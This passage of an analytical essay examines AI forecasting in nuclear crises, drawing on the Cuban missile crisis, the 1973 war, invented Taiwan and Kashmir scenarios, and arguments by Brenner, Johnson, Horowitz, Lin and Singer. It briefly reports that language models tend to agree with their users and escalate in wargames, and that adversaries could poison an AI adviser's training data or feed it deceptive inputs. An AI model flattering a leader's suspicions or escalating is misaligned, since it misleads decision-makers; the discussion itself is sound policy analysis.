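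Kent, whose board produced the estimate, explained afterwards that his analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they turned to precedent. The Soviet Union had been careful in earlier crises. Americans were furious about a communist government in Cuba, and the analysts assumed that Moscow knew this. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) criticises them for never testing that assumption. Kent remained unrepentant: "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake."

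From 10 August the CIA's own director, John McCone, warned colleagues that offensive missiles might be going into Cuba, arguing that the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear missiles and would try to catch up. When a U-2 spy plane photographed anti-aircraft missile sites on 29 August, he inferred that they were there to stop American planes from seeing something else. He was partly wrong, since the Soviet plan was to protect the nuclear missiles from air attack. But he had the same history to work from as Kent's analysts, and he reached a better answer by asking what Khrushchev stood to gain. Whether learning from the past leads to the mistake Brenner describes depends on which parts of the past the forecaster thinks relevant.

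Brenner links the mistake to a 38-day period in which, he writes, the United States flew no U-2s over Cuba. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) gives a different account based on declassified files. On 10 September, officials who feared losing a plane replaced the one remaining overflight planned for that month with four less risky missions, two outside Cuban airspace and two over small parts of central and eastern Cuba. Bad weather then delayed the missions. Recognisable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area, in the west, on 17 or 18 September, only a day or two before the agencies issued their estimate. Full overflights would therefore probably not have corrected the estimate in time, but they could have found the missiles well before 14 October, when a U-2 photographed them.

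A modern government could use satellites, which put no pilot at risk, and have software check every image for new construction. Software could also have matched an agent's report of secret work near San Cristóbal with two refugees' descriptions of large missiles heading west, a connection that CIA officers made in September. But it could not have found proof by 19 September. Kent writes that only eight of more than a thousand observers' reports over six months pointed to strategic missiles. At most three of the eight should have changed anyone's mind, and none of those had arrived when his board finished.

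A numerical forecast might have done more for the decision about flights. On 9 October an Air Force colonel told officials that the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba was one in six. Suppose that analysts had put the chance of missiles at only 10 per cent. If V is the value of finding missiles early, L is the harm from losing a plane, and a flight would be sure to find any missiles, the flight is worth making when:

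0.10 × V > (1/6) × L

Officials who valued early discovery at more than about 1.7 times the harm of losing a plane might have sent one while still believing that there were probably no missiles.

They might also have ignored the number. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suspected that some of the flights' planners wanted an incident that would push President Kennedy into invading. McCone had added to that suspicion by proposing a staged provocation at the American base at Guantánamo. By late September, CIA officers who wanted a flight over San Cristóbal asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to request it, because they feared that officials would discount anything from the CIA. Those officials would have had little more reason to trust a percentage from the CIA's software. A language model could have written out the argument that Khrushchev would gamble, but McCone had already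 made it in person.

### Egypt and Syria, 1973

Israel had much better evidence in October 1973. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the war for the Israeli government, found that military intelligence had received numerous warnings in the days before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Its research department interpreted them in light of its belief, later known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Shalom (2024) describes the usual account, in which Israeli officers assumed that Egypt's leaders knew they were weaker and feared a crushing defeat.

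The forces along the two fronts were larger than ever before and in unprecedented positions. The department decided that the Syrians were deploying for defence and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise like those of earlier years. On 5 October it began to have doubts, but it still rated the probability of war as low, or even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, reported that war would start at 18.00. It started at about 14.00, before Israel could mobilise its reserves in an orderly way.

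A modern system could have compared the deployment with every earlier exercise and shown that it did not match. It could also have given the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister a second estimate, since the only one they received came from Zeira's department. But if the department's officers had trained a model on past Egyptian exercises, none of which had ended in war, it might have learned the conception as thoroughly as they had. Several models trained on the same records would probably have produced similar forecasts, and Brenner warns that such consensus makes surprise more likely.

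Listening to more Egyptian conversations might not have helped either. On 4 October at least 93 per cent of Egypt's officers did not know that they were about to go to war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. They could talk sincerely about the exercise because they believed it was only an exercise.

A warning also depends on people to pass it on. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack just before the war. According to Ahronheim in *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, Zeira's assistant later told the commission that Zeira had ordered a delay in distributing dramatic intelligence that came in on the last night before the war. A machine's warning could have been delayed in the same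 way.

The commission also blamed Israel's dependence on warning. Zeira had promised that he would always give enough notice to mobilise the reserves, and the army had no detailed plan for holding off both enemies with its regular forces alone. A forecasting system with a good record could encourage the same dependence. The commission thought that the chief of staff should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week simply because enemy forces were ready to attack. Handel (1977) concluded in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* that every army must prepare to fight a war that begins with a surprise attack.

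### Why the riskier attack can be safer

Handel's paradox, that a risky attack becomes safer because the victim does not expect it, can be put in numbers. Suppose an attacker can choose between a cautious plan and a bold one, and the defender has enough troops to guard against only one of them. These are invented chances of success:

| Attacker's plan | If the defender guards against it | If the defender guards against the other plan |
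|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 60% |
| Bold | 5% | 80% |

A defender who thinks the bold plan is absurd will always guard against the cautious one. The attacker then has an 80 per cent chance of success with the bold plan and 50 per cent with the cautious one, so the plan that looked reckless is safer. Wirtz reports that an Israeli analyst warned in July 2023 that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of its invasion plan, and that soldiers watching the border kept reporting rehearsals for breaching the fence. Officers dismissed these reports, as they had dismissed the plan itself.

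If a forecasting system persuaded the defender always to guard against the bold plan, the attacker would do better with the cautious one, and the forecast would be wrong again. The defender's best answer is to guard against the bold plan at random, about 35 per cent of the time, which gives the attacker about a 54 per cent chance of success whichever plan he picks. The bold plan then has no advantage, and the defender does not need to predict which plan is coming.

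The paradox is weaker when the attack is nuclear. Surprise makes a first strike safer only to the extent that it prevents retaliation. If the victim's submarines survive and can still receive orders, the attacker faces devastating retaliation even if nobody saw the strike coming.

### Warnings that prevent attacks

A successful warning can also distort the evidence that forecasters learn from. In ten hypothetical crises, the chance of an attack is 40 per cent if the threatened government does nothing and 10 per cent if it raises its alert. Each time, a forecaster says 40 per cent and the government raises its alert, and one attack comes instead of four. Anyone who compares the forecasts with the outcomes will wrongly conclude that the forecasts were four times too high.

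If engineers then retrain the forecasting model on those ten crises, it will learn to say 10 per cent. The government, reassured, stops raising its alert, and the true chance of an attack goes back up to 40 per cent. Recording what the government did in each crisis would help, but if it always responded to serious warnings, there are no cases of inaction to compare. (A forecast can also provoke the attack it predicts, which spoils the evidence in the opposite direction.)

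A bad forecaster can use the same reasoning to excuse every false alarm. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Egyptian attack likely and none came, but that alone does not show whether Egypt held back or had never meant to attack then. Usually only the other side's records could settle the matter, and they may stay closed for decades.

### Deception and useful uncertainty

According to Heitchue (2022), the officers who ran the Soviet missile deployment to Cuba in 1962 hid the destination from their own units and issued some of them winter clothing. But they did not camouflage the missile sites, and the U-2 found them. Wirtz writes that before October 2023 Hamas discussed its attack only through couriers and secure landlines, while on channels that Israel had penetrated it talked openly about avoiding war. Forecasting software that relied on those intercepts would have repeatedly received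 false evidence that Hamas wanted to avoid war.

In a 2018 study for RAND, the American research organisation, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reported that many experts feared an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI adviser by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating the information it receives in a crisis. A government might repeat a threatening troop movement every spring until a model classified it as routine. It might also plant the same false story in many places, so that a language model searching the news counted one lie as several independent reports.

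Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI can increase uncertainty in war as well as reduce it. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains why Geist doubts that more data will reveal everything on a battlefield. Some of the data will be false, and to decide which reports to distrust, an analyst needs a theory that the reports themselves cannot provide. The computation can also become unmanageable. Forty reports, each either true or false, can combine in about a trillion ways, and each further report doubles that number. Lin notes that this difficulty applies to the worst cases. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

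The side that is hiding also has an advantage, because it knows its own submarines and launchers better than the searcher does and so can test decoys and other countermeasures on its own simulators before using them. Karadeniz (2025), in a review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes what Geist calls fog-of-war machines, which combine deepfakes, false radar and radio signals, and objects designed to fool image-recognition software. Their users want every sensor reading to support several contradictory interpretations.

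This kind of uncertainty can support deterrence, because a state planning a disarming first strike needs to be confident that it has found nearly all of its rival's weapons. Suppose the rival has 20 mobile launchers. If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has a 36 per cent chance of finding them all (0.95²⁰). If decoys cut the chance for each launcher to 80 per cent, the attacker's chance of finding them all falls to about 1 per cent. A planner who knows this has a strong reason not to attack, and the rival has less reason to launch early for fear of losing its weapons.

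But a government needs different information to plan an attack than to recognise one. Decoys that hide a rival's launchers from a first strike may also hide whether the launchers are preparing to fire. The leader in the example would then be less able to attack successfully and less sure that nobody was about to attack her. Which effect matters more depends on how well her forces could survive a strike. Karadeniz observes that Geist says little about regions such as South Asia and gives no specific advice on managing crises, though regional nuclear rivals may have smaller forces and less time to work out what is real.

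### Making surprise rarer

Kent thought that no intelligence system could be close to 100 per cent sure of predicting what a foreign government would do in a situation like Cuba. He was surely right, but a system that falls far short of that can still be worth having. Holland estimates that if the missiles had stayed hidden for another week to ten days, the Americans would have found them at about the time they judged some ready to launch. Kennedy would then have found it harder to begin with a blockade. A system that found the missiles two weeks sooner would have given him more time, even if it had never predicted Khrushchev's decision to send them.

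AI progress has challenged Brenner's claim about historical data more than any other part of his case. The claim fits statistical models better than language models, which can reason about options that no leader has taken before. Human analysts can also make the mistake that Brenner expects of machines, as Kent's did.

A fair test is to ask a language model about events after its training and see whether it assigns sensible probabilities to unprecedented ones. Good results would count against Brenner's claim, but they would be weaker evidence about forecasting in a nuclear crisis, because a government planning a surprise attack would try to deceive the forecaster, while most test questions concern events that nobody is trying to hide.

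## The case that machine-made futures distort judgement

Brenner worries that leaders will receive bad forecasts or ignore good ones. Johnson (2026), a senior lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, worries more that leaders will believe what the software shows them. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* defines synthetic foresight as the adversary intentions, escalation paths and futures that AI generates for decision-makers. Johnson fears that this material will make a nuclear crisis more dangerous by changing what leaders think is likely and what they think the enemy wants, even if nobody connects the software to a weapon.

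### From too little information to too many futures

Scholars of nuclear crises have mostly explained leaders' mistakes by what the leaders did not know. For example, a government may misread its rival's signals, or bargain without knowing how much the rival will risk. Johnson thinks leaders may soon face a different problem, which is having too many plausible accounts of what a rival might do next. A language model can write a hundred in an afternoon, all fluent and complete, but the leader still won't know what the rival intends.

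Suppose a leader's staff ask a generative system how the movement of a missile brigade might lead to war. This is a foresight exercise that commits nobody to anything. The system ranks the resulting scenarios and gives each a percentage to help the staff choose among them. The top-ranked scenario reaches the leader with a map, an animation of missiles in flight and some recommended steps. It now looks like a forecast, and the steps make it look like an instruction too, although nobody has checked the percentage against any record of past accuracy.

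Johnson gives several reasons why a leader might accept a machine-made future. People tend to trust an estimate that is precise and coherent, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the illusion of validity. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so a leader who suspects an attack may get back a more eloquent version of her own suspicion. Human advisers have biases too, and Betts thought leaders could not act without preconceptions. But a leader who has worked with a general for years knows what he always fears, whereas a model's assumptions are hidden in its training data. Some armed forces may not look for those assumptions. Johnson reports that the Russian military has described AI as a tool to "eliminate uncertainty" in planning for deterrence.

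Too many futures could also make a leader hesitate. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Johnson also considers this a danger, because commanders in a crisis need to act quickly. But if both haste and delay count as damage, the theory needs a standard for how long a leader should hesitate. That standard would have to depend on the time available, since ten minutes of doubt could be disastrous with missiles in the air but do little harm when the decision is due the next day.

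### How an unlikely war becomes a planning assumption

Military planners have always had to imagine wars they do not expect. During the Cold War the American physicist Herman Kahn argued, to much criticism, that states had a duty to consider how a nuclear war might be fought. Johnson does not object to imagining such wars, but fears that planners will forget how unlikely they are.

The problem begins when people trust a system too much, perhaps because it converses like a person, and have little time to check it. The system repeatedly generates scenarios that end in nuclear use, each improbable but well told. Planners see one of them so often that they write a response to it into their contingency plans. Officers rehearse the plan, and their successors inherit it without knowing that it was based on one scenario among many. In Johnson's example, a model frequently simulates a Chinese nuclear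 response to American naval activity in the Taiwan Strait. Such a response has little basis in history, but American planners who have seen it simulated many times may come to see extreme moves as normal.

Analysts have usually avoided predicting very unlikely disasters, because such predictions nearly always look wrong afterwards and damage their reputations. AI programs would reverse this habit, since they have no reputation at risk and will generate as many disaster scenarios as users request.

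The harm can occur without any new evidence. Suppose the leader would disperse her bombers if she thought the chance of an attack was above 10 per cent, and the evidence supports 3 per cent. After watching the attack forty times in simulations, she feels the chance is about 15 per cent and gives the order. The simulations should not have changed her estimate, because her staff had asked for scenarios that ended in an attack.

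Yet too little exposure to unlikely attacks has also done harm. The officers who refused to play out an attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 needed to take an improbable event more seriously, and Schelling complained that governments watch for too few dangers. Scenarios help if they change what people prepare for without changing how likely people think those events are. Johnson's mechanism depends on people being unable to prepare for an event without also revising their sense of its odds. The effect would be stronger if the scenarios leaned towards war, and Johnson cites wargames in which language models escalated when neutrality was the rational choice. One suspected cause is a shortage of training material on how crises calmed down.

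### How ambiguous conduct becomes hostile intent

A rival that moves its launchers may be rehearsing, hiding, threatening or preparing to fire. A system that must fill in an "intent" field will reduce these possibilities to one label, perhaps with a confidence level. The leader treats the label as a finding. She then notices the reports that fit it, a tendency Wohlstetter found in people generally, and interprets doubtful reports as further support. She may strike first, or take a precaution that her rival mistakes for preparation to strike.

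The same process can hide a real attack if the system labels the preparations as routine. Johnson also thinks the scenarios could alarm an adversary. A government that learned its rival had been simulating strikes on its command bunkers might mistake the simulations for a plan.

Johnson illustrates the problem using Iran's missile attack of 23 June 2025 on Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities two days earlier. Described without context, the attack was a ballistic missile strike on the largest American base in the Middle East. Johnson argues that Iran calibrated it to avoid casualties and that human analysts recognised this restraint, whereas a generative system might have recorded only aggression.

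Iran's attack on the U.S. base in Qatar showed many signs of restraint. Parry, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report in *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* that Iran launched 14 missiles, which a senior Iranian official said was one for each American bomb. American and allied forces intercepted 13 and let the other fly off harmlessly. Qatar's foreign ministry said the base had been evacuated before the attack, and satellite images taken six days earlier showed that unsheltered aircraft had already moved elsewhere. Iran had also warned Qatar of the attack, and the warning reached the United States. Axios' *No casualties reported after Iran missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar* (2025) records that President Trump thanked Iran for "early notice" three hours after the attack. About two hours later he announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

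The advance notice weakens this example. Iran had told analysts what it was about to do, so they did not need a deep knowledge of its culture to infer its restraint. Either software or a person with only radar tracks would have missed that restraint. A language model with access to the message from Qatar would have had the same clue as the analysts. Whether it would have used the clue properly is unknown, because Johnson's misreading is hypothetical and not the result of a trial.

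Even a restrained attack can go wrong. Parry and colleagues recount that Iran gave similar notice in January 2020 before firing missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and that the missiles injured at least 64 American service members. Trump did not retaliate on either occasion, but before the 2025 attack he had threatened to respond if Iran harmed any Americans. A single missile landing in the wrong place could have started another round of attacks, whatever Iran intended.

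Knowing Iran's record could also have misled people. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and this time Iran hit military and civilian targets across the Gulf. Heiran-Nia and Doroh, two researchers on the region, write that Iran fired at least 2,000 ballistic missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates and caused widespread damage to Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex. They explain that Iran saw this war as a threat to its existence. Anyone who concluded from 2020 and 2025 that Iran limits its retaliation would have been badly wrong in 2026. Johnson is right that an attack's meaning depends on its context, but human analysts can also rely on a context that no longer applies.

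### How each side's precautions confirm the other's fears

Exaggerated odds and mistaken labels become more dangerous when both governments use such software. One government's system rates an attack as likely, so the government raises its alert level. The rival's system classifies the alert as preparation for a strike, and the rival mobilises. The first system counts the mobilisation as new evidence and raises its estimate. Each government thinks it is responding sensibly to the other, and they may end up in a crisis that neither wanted. Johnson calls this a synthetic feedback loop.

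Governments frightened one another in this way long before they had computers. Johnson quotes an older warning from Betts that precautionary escalation may act as a self-fulfilling prophecy. AI could speed up the process and add apparent confirmation. When the estimate rises, the leader thinks her system was right, although her own alert caused the adversary's movements that raised the estimate. A system could allow for this only if it had a full record of her forces' moves.

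Johnson expects several ordinary habits to keep the loop going. Planners who assume the worst put forces on higher alert or prepare to launch on warning. Once a scenario is in the plans, bureaucratic momentum keeps it there. Leaders under pressure also tend to act even when waiting would be safer, a tendency psychologists call action bias. A scenario written to warn against escalation can then become an argument for moving first. A spiral is not certain, because the exchange dies down if each side answers an alert with a smaller one.

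### Fear, urgency and the sense of time

Johnson also argues that a realistic simulation of missiles falling on a leader's own capital could bring on strong feelings, because imagining an event can bring on some of the feelings of living through it. Johnson links these feelings to dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and to cortisol, a stress hormone. Raised dopamine may make events seem to unfold faster than they do, and cortisol makes people more vigilant. A leader in this state might consider fewer possibilities, see more threat and take risks sooner.

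Some laboratory findings fit this account. In *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*, Sarigiannidis, Grillon and colleagues (2020) showed volunteers pictures of faces and asked whether each had stayed on the screen for a short or a long time. In some parts of the test, the volunteers knew they might receive a painful electric shock at any moment. Across three experiments with 70 people, they judged the same intervals to be shorter under this threat, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.68). The effect also appeared in an experiment where no shock ever came, so worry alone was enough to cause it. The researchers suggest that worry draws attention away from the passing of time. If this held over longer periods, a leader might feel that 20 minutes had passed when it was really 30, and events would seem to be moving faster than they were.

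Fear of a definite event may work differently. When a shock always followed a particular picture, Sarigiannidis and colleagues found no reliable change in the sense of time. But *Opposing Subjective Temporal Experiences in Response to Unpredictable and Predictable Fear-Relevant Stimuli* cites many studies in which people judged frightening faces, scenes and sounds to last longer than neutral ones. In an early experiment, people overestimated the length of intervals that ended in a shock. A vague threat of war might therefore make time seem to pass faster, while a simulation of a particular missile about to land might make it seem to pass more slowly.

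The evidence on dopamine is also mixed. Sadibolova, DiMarco and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-second and multi-second dopamine dynamics underlie variability in human time perception*, measured dopamine directly in the brains of six patients who judged intervals of about a second during surgery for Parkinson's disease. Brief bursts of dopamine were associated with judging an interval too short, which fits Johnson's claim. Slower changes, over several minutes, showed no such link, and older drug studies had associated higher dopamine with intervals that felt longer.

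Experimental results are also mixed on whether stress makes people reckless. *Risky decision-making in the balloon analogue risk task* treats the link between acute stress and riskier choices as established but small. But the volunteers in *Making decisions immediately post-stress* took fewer risks just after stress, perhaps because the safe option was a certain win and needed less thought. If stress pushes people towards whatever takes least effort, a frightened leader might put off the decision or accept the recommendation already on her screen.

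Nobody in these experiments watched a simulated war, and the timing tests used intervals of less than three seconds. The argument depends on three inferences: that a generated scenario would frighten an experienced leader enough to matter, that an effect on seconds would carry over to hours, and that a leader who feels hurried gives the order sooner. A leader could correct her sense of time by looking at a clock, although in the two fictional crises that Johnson uses to illustrate the theory, the clock on the wall makes things worse.

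### Two invented crises

In an imaginary crisis set in 2028, an American aircraft carrier group moves closer to Taiwan after a series of Chinese drills. Starfire, an American AI system, shows an 82 per cent probability that China will fire missiles at Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours, its highest figure yet. An intelligence officer says the Chinese movements could be a drill or a show of force. Another officer says the AI has been wrong before and diplomatic channels are still open. Admiral Lewis glances at the countdown on the screen, replies that they do not have "the luxury of doubt" and invokes Pearl Harbor.

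American forces go on higher alert and disperse nuclear-capable aircraft. Chinese commanders think the Americans are preparing to destroy China's leadership, and their own software gives a 91 per cent chance of an American strike within 48 hours. China mobilises its missile brigades, and Starfire's estimate rises to 95 per cent.

Lewis's judgement fails when he looks at the countdown. He treats the 96 hours in which China might attack as though they had almost run out, when he still has time to question the estimate and call Beijing. He asks what will happen if Starfire is right and the Americans wait, but not how the dispersal will look to Beijing if Starfire is wrong. The deadline on the display is enough to explain this mistake, without any change in his sense of time.

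If the 82 per cent estimate were accurate, Lewis would be right to do something. He could put air defence crews on watch and move people into shelters without sending nuclear-capable aircraft anywhere. The estimate gives an event and a time limit, so it is a forecast from the start, and this is not quite a case of mistaking a scenario for a forecast. The animated missile arcs and simulated Chinese decisions around the number are the scenarios, and they make an unchecked estimate look like something already happening.

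The other crisis is set in 2029, after a bombing in Kashmir. India's fictional system, Trinetra, shows a 74 per cent probability that Pakistan is preparing nuclear signalling within 72 hours, and labels Pakistan's intent "escalatory". It gives weight to fuel convoys at night and closed roads near missile brigades. A senior analyst objects that the convoys match Pakistan's annual exercise. Nobody has seen warheads fitted to missiles or sent to short-range missile units, military communications are routine, and Pakistan is saying privately that it wants to de-escalate. She also brings up the attack on Al Udeid. The defence minister decides that India cannot take the risk and orders a higher state of readiness and the quiet dispersal of some forces.

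Pakistan's system, Shaheen, then shows an 81 per cent probability that India is preparing a pre-emptive strike on Pakistan's leadership. Pakistan announces a readiness check, moves a missile battery and closes two bases. Trinetra changes its label to "hostile", and India's prime minister goes ahead with the alert.

Judgement fails when the minister says India cannot gamble, because raising the alert is also a gamble. Nobody answers the analyst's specific reasons for thinking that Pakistan is holding an exercise. She has to prove that Pakistan is harmless, even though Trinetra's prediction is accepted without proof. Trinetra also predicted only signalling, which might mean moving weapons to show resolve. India then disperses its forces quietly, which leaves Pakistan to guess what the movements mean. Iran had avoided that mistake by telling Qatar about its attack in advance.

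Johnson wrote both stories with the help of language models, including ChatGPT, partly to see how such models portray a crisis. Critics have found that these models favour escalation and tidy chains of cause and effect, so the models may have influenced how the stories end. The stories illustrate the theory but do not test it, because an author could just as easily have the admiral telephone Beijing and learn that the drills end on Friday. They are more useful for showing researchers what to watch for when real officers face the same choices.

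### Could the same software calm people down?

Holmes and Wheeler hope that AI's unemotional analysis will help leaders to understand a frightened rival. Johnson answers that the leaders reading it will still be emotional. Even if a system correctly concluded that the greatest danger lay in failing to cooperate, its readers would be frightened, and frightened people readily accept whatever confirms their fears. Simulations of attack may also make the worst outcomes so vivid that leaders overlook the others.

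This answer is more convincing for some uses of AI than for others. Holmes and Wheeler discuss software that suggests several motives for the same act, while Johnson is mainly concerned with software that simulates the enemy's intentions and the path to war. The same language model could do either, depending on the request. A leader who asked only how the rival might attack would get little help in recognising the rival's fear.

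Leo Keay argues in the RUSI essay that the greatest strategic catastrophes come less from irrationality than from overconfidence in a simple picture of how a war will go, and that a large range of simulated wars can show leaders where their picture is wrong. The people in Johnson's stories see only one prediction, displayed in large figures with an accompanying film. The stories are therefore better evidence against that kind of display than against generating many futures.

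Johnson does not think the harms are inevitable. With suitable institutions and design, the same systems could support restraint, filter out false alarms, give leaders more time and generate alternatives that challenge their existing beliefs. Johnson's article on foxes and hedgehogs concedes more, giving a leader's way of thinking as much weight as the workings of the AI. These concessions make the theory more plausible, but it also predicts less. It now predicts that judgement will suffer when hurried people place too much trust in a system that emphasises one future, and Johnson's proposals for training and deliberate pauses aim to change those conditions.

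### Which claims researchers can test

Four of Johnson's claims are about things that researchers can measure, at least in exercises and on past cases.

| Claim | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes restraint or routine activity for hostility | Give a system the evidence from episodes it cannot have read about, and compare its labels with what happened | It makes no more such mistakes than good analysts do |
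| Leaders defer to its estimates | Give officials the same evidence with and without an estimate, and with and without an animation | Their judgements change only when the estimate deserves it |
| Generated scenarios lean towards escalation | Give language models and human players the same crises | Both escalate about equally often |
| Forecasts on both sides feed each other | Have pairs of teams play the same crisis, some with forecasting systems and some without | Alerts rise no faster among the teams with the systems |

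Other parts of the theory are conceptual. Johnson calls synthetic foresight a distinct "epistemic force", meaning that it changes how people form beliefs about the future as well as informing them. He also describes generative AI as a "synthetic cognitive actor". No experiment could settle whether a program is one, and the dangers would be just as serious if it were not.

Researchers could, however, test whether synthetic foresight affects people differently from older kinds. Human staffs have long written vivid scenarios and presented them with maps and films. Researchers could show the same scenario to two groups of officials, telling one group that a planning staff had written it and the other that an AI system had. If both groups reacted similarly, Johnson would have described an old weakness that AI could be used to exploit more often and more cheaply. If the officials who believed that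 AI had written it were more willing to raise the alert level, the authority people give to AI would be a separate danger.

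## The case that weapons and politics matter more than forecasts

Brenner and Johnson both write about how leaders treat a forecast. Other writers think the forecast matters less than the weapons. In their view, the effect of an AI estimate depends on what a leader's forces can survive and what she would risk a war to get.

### Two leaders and one warning

Two leaders each hear that there is a 60 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within three days. One has submarines at sea that the rival cannot find. The other keeps all his missiles and bombers at a few known bases. Each must decide whether to put the forces on high alert. If p is the probability of an attack, L is the loss that an alert would prevent and C is the harm it would do if no attack was coming, the alert is worthwhile when:

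p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (L + C)

These are invented figures for the two leaders:

| Leader's forces | Loss an alert would prevent (L) | Harm if no attack was coming (C) | Alert is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| A few known bases | 160 | 40 | 20% |

An attack would be a catastrophe for either country, but L includes only the losses that raising the alert would prevent. The leader with submarines would save only a few bombers by raising it, so she waits. The leader with exposed bases could lose his whole means of retaliation if he didn't, so he raises the alert. Each would make the same choice whether the forecast was 30 or 75 per cent.

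Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, apply similar reasoning to the United States. Its land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, so it is prepared to launch them on warning of an attack. If it relied on submarines and aircraft instead, a president could wait for confirmation that warheads had landed before retaliating. The president would be under much less pressure to decide quickly, and an attacker would gain less by striking first.

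What leaders want matters too. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that matter enough to the Russians. A leader who would rather give up a disputed island than risk nuclear war might open talks whether the forecast was 20 per cent or 60.

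### Horowitz on confidence and experience

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, uses this reasoning to predict which states will take risks with AI. A state that trusts its second-strike force has little to gain from a fast but unreliable system, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders early in a war may accept the unreliability to get the speed. Horowitz thinks this may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. North Korea and even Pakistan might be more tempted still. Autocrats may also favor AI because it would make them less dependent on soldiers who might disobey.

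*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a state that fears a crippling first strike adopts an automated system, like the Soviet Dead Hand, to ensure it can retaliate. Most of Horowitz's examples also concern automation, not forecasts that a leader reads. But a frightened government would also have more reason to buy a forecasting system before anyone had tested it properly and to act quickly on its estimates.

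Horowitz expects trust in AI to change with experience. At first, people rely on a new system more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias. After accidents and disappointments, they underrate it, even though it is improving. Union generals in the American Civil War, for instance, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. Eventually, trust matches performance. In a nuclear crisis, a leader who trusts software too much may act on a false warning, and one who trusts it too little may ignore good evidence that a warning is false. Horowitz adds that a little too much distrust could be a useful safeguard.

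People need feedback to learn how far to trust a system. A pilot can see every day whether the autopilot holds its course, but a leader may receive only a few serious nuclear warnings in a career and never learn whether those warnings were right. Horowitz presents these stages as a conceptual model and says there is not yet enough evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

### Lin's test for each use of AI

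Herbert Lin thinks it makes little sense to ask whether AI in general is good or bad for nuclear safety. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, he points out that autocomplete software at a nuclear headquarters is harmless, and that nobody seriously proposes letting software decide to launch. Governments should judge the many uses in between one at a time and consider which weapons each would serve. A false alarm is more dangerous when a state might launch its silo missiles on warning, so getting rid of those missiles would reduce the danger from faulty software.

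Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes would do little harm.
- Companies are developing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Someone can check it against the truth.
- The rest of the system can work without it.
- There is a way to limit the damage if it fails.

The more of these conditions a use of AI meets, the more sense it makes, though Lin does not combine them into a score because they have no common unit. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on them. Predicting a rival's attack meets some of them, since companies already sell forecasting tools, analysts can keep working without them, and a warning given weeks ahead leaves time for review. But a mistake could be disastrous, and Lin considers judging intent a poor task for AI because the answer is subjective. The tool also becomes riskier as a crisis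 develops, because a leader who must answer by evening has little time to review anything.

Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, separates the risks of a state's own AI from the risks of its adversary's AI, which might make the state's nuclear forces easier to destroy. Although a government can limit its own use of AI, it cannot easily check a rival's, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not software. Lin therefore expects no reliable treaty on the matter. A leader who applied all six conditions to her own software could still fear her rival's.

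### Why people might still start a nuclear war

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that political leaders, who are usually self-confident, will neither give a machine control of nuclear weapons nor follow its advice against their own judgement. Singer thinks authoritarian leaders are even less likely to give up control, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Researchers who examined more than 9,000 of the Chinese military's AI-related requests for proposals found none for nuclear decisions. Armed forces mainly want AI for fast conventional fighting, as in the 2026 war with Iran, when American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks.

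Singer nevertheless believes that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war. One reason is an unusually anxious arms race. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to its 3,700, but leaders seem to think that falling behind in AI would leave them helpless. Another reason is that leaders may miscalculate. Armies are learning to use AI for deception, AI systems make errors, and leaders who do not understand the technology may overestimate what it can do. Before the First World War, many leaders wrongly believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, which encouraged them to go to war quickly.

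The third danger is speed. AI-enabled guidance helps hypersonic glide weapons manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the country under attack detects them later. Singer estimates that this could cut the time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, and wants arms control to focus on these weapons. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) had already warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon.

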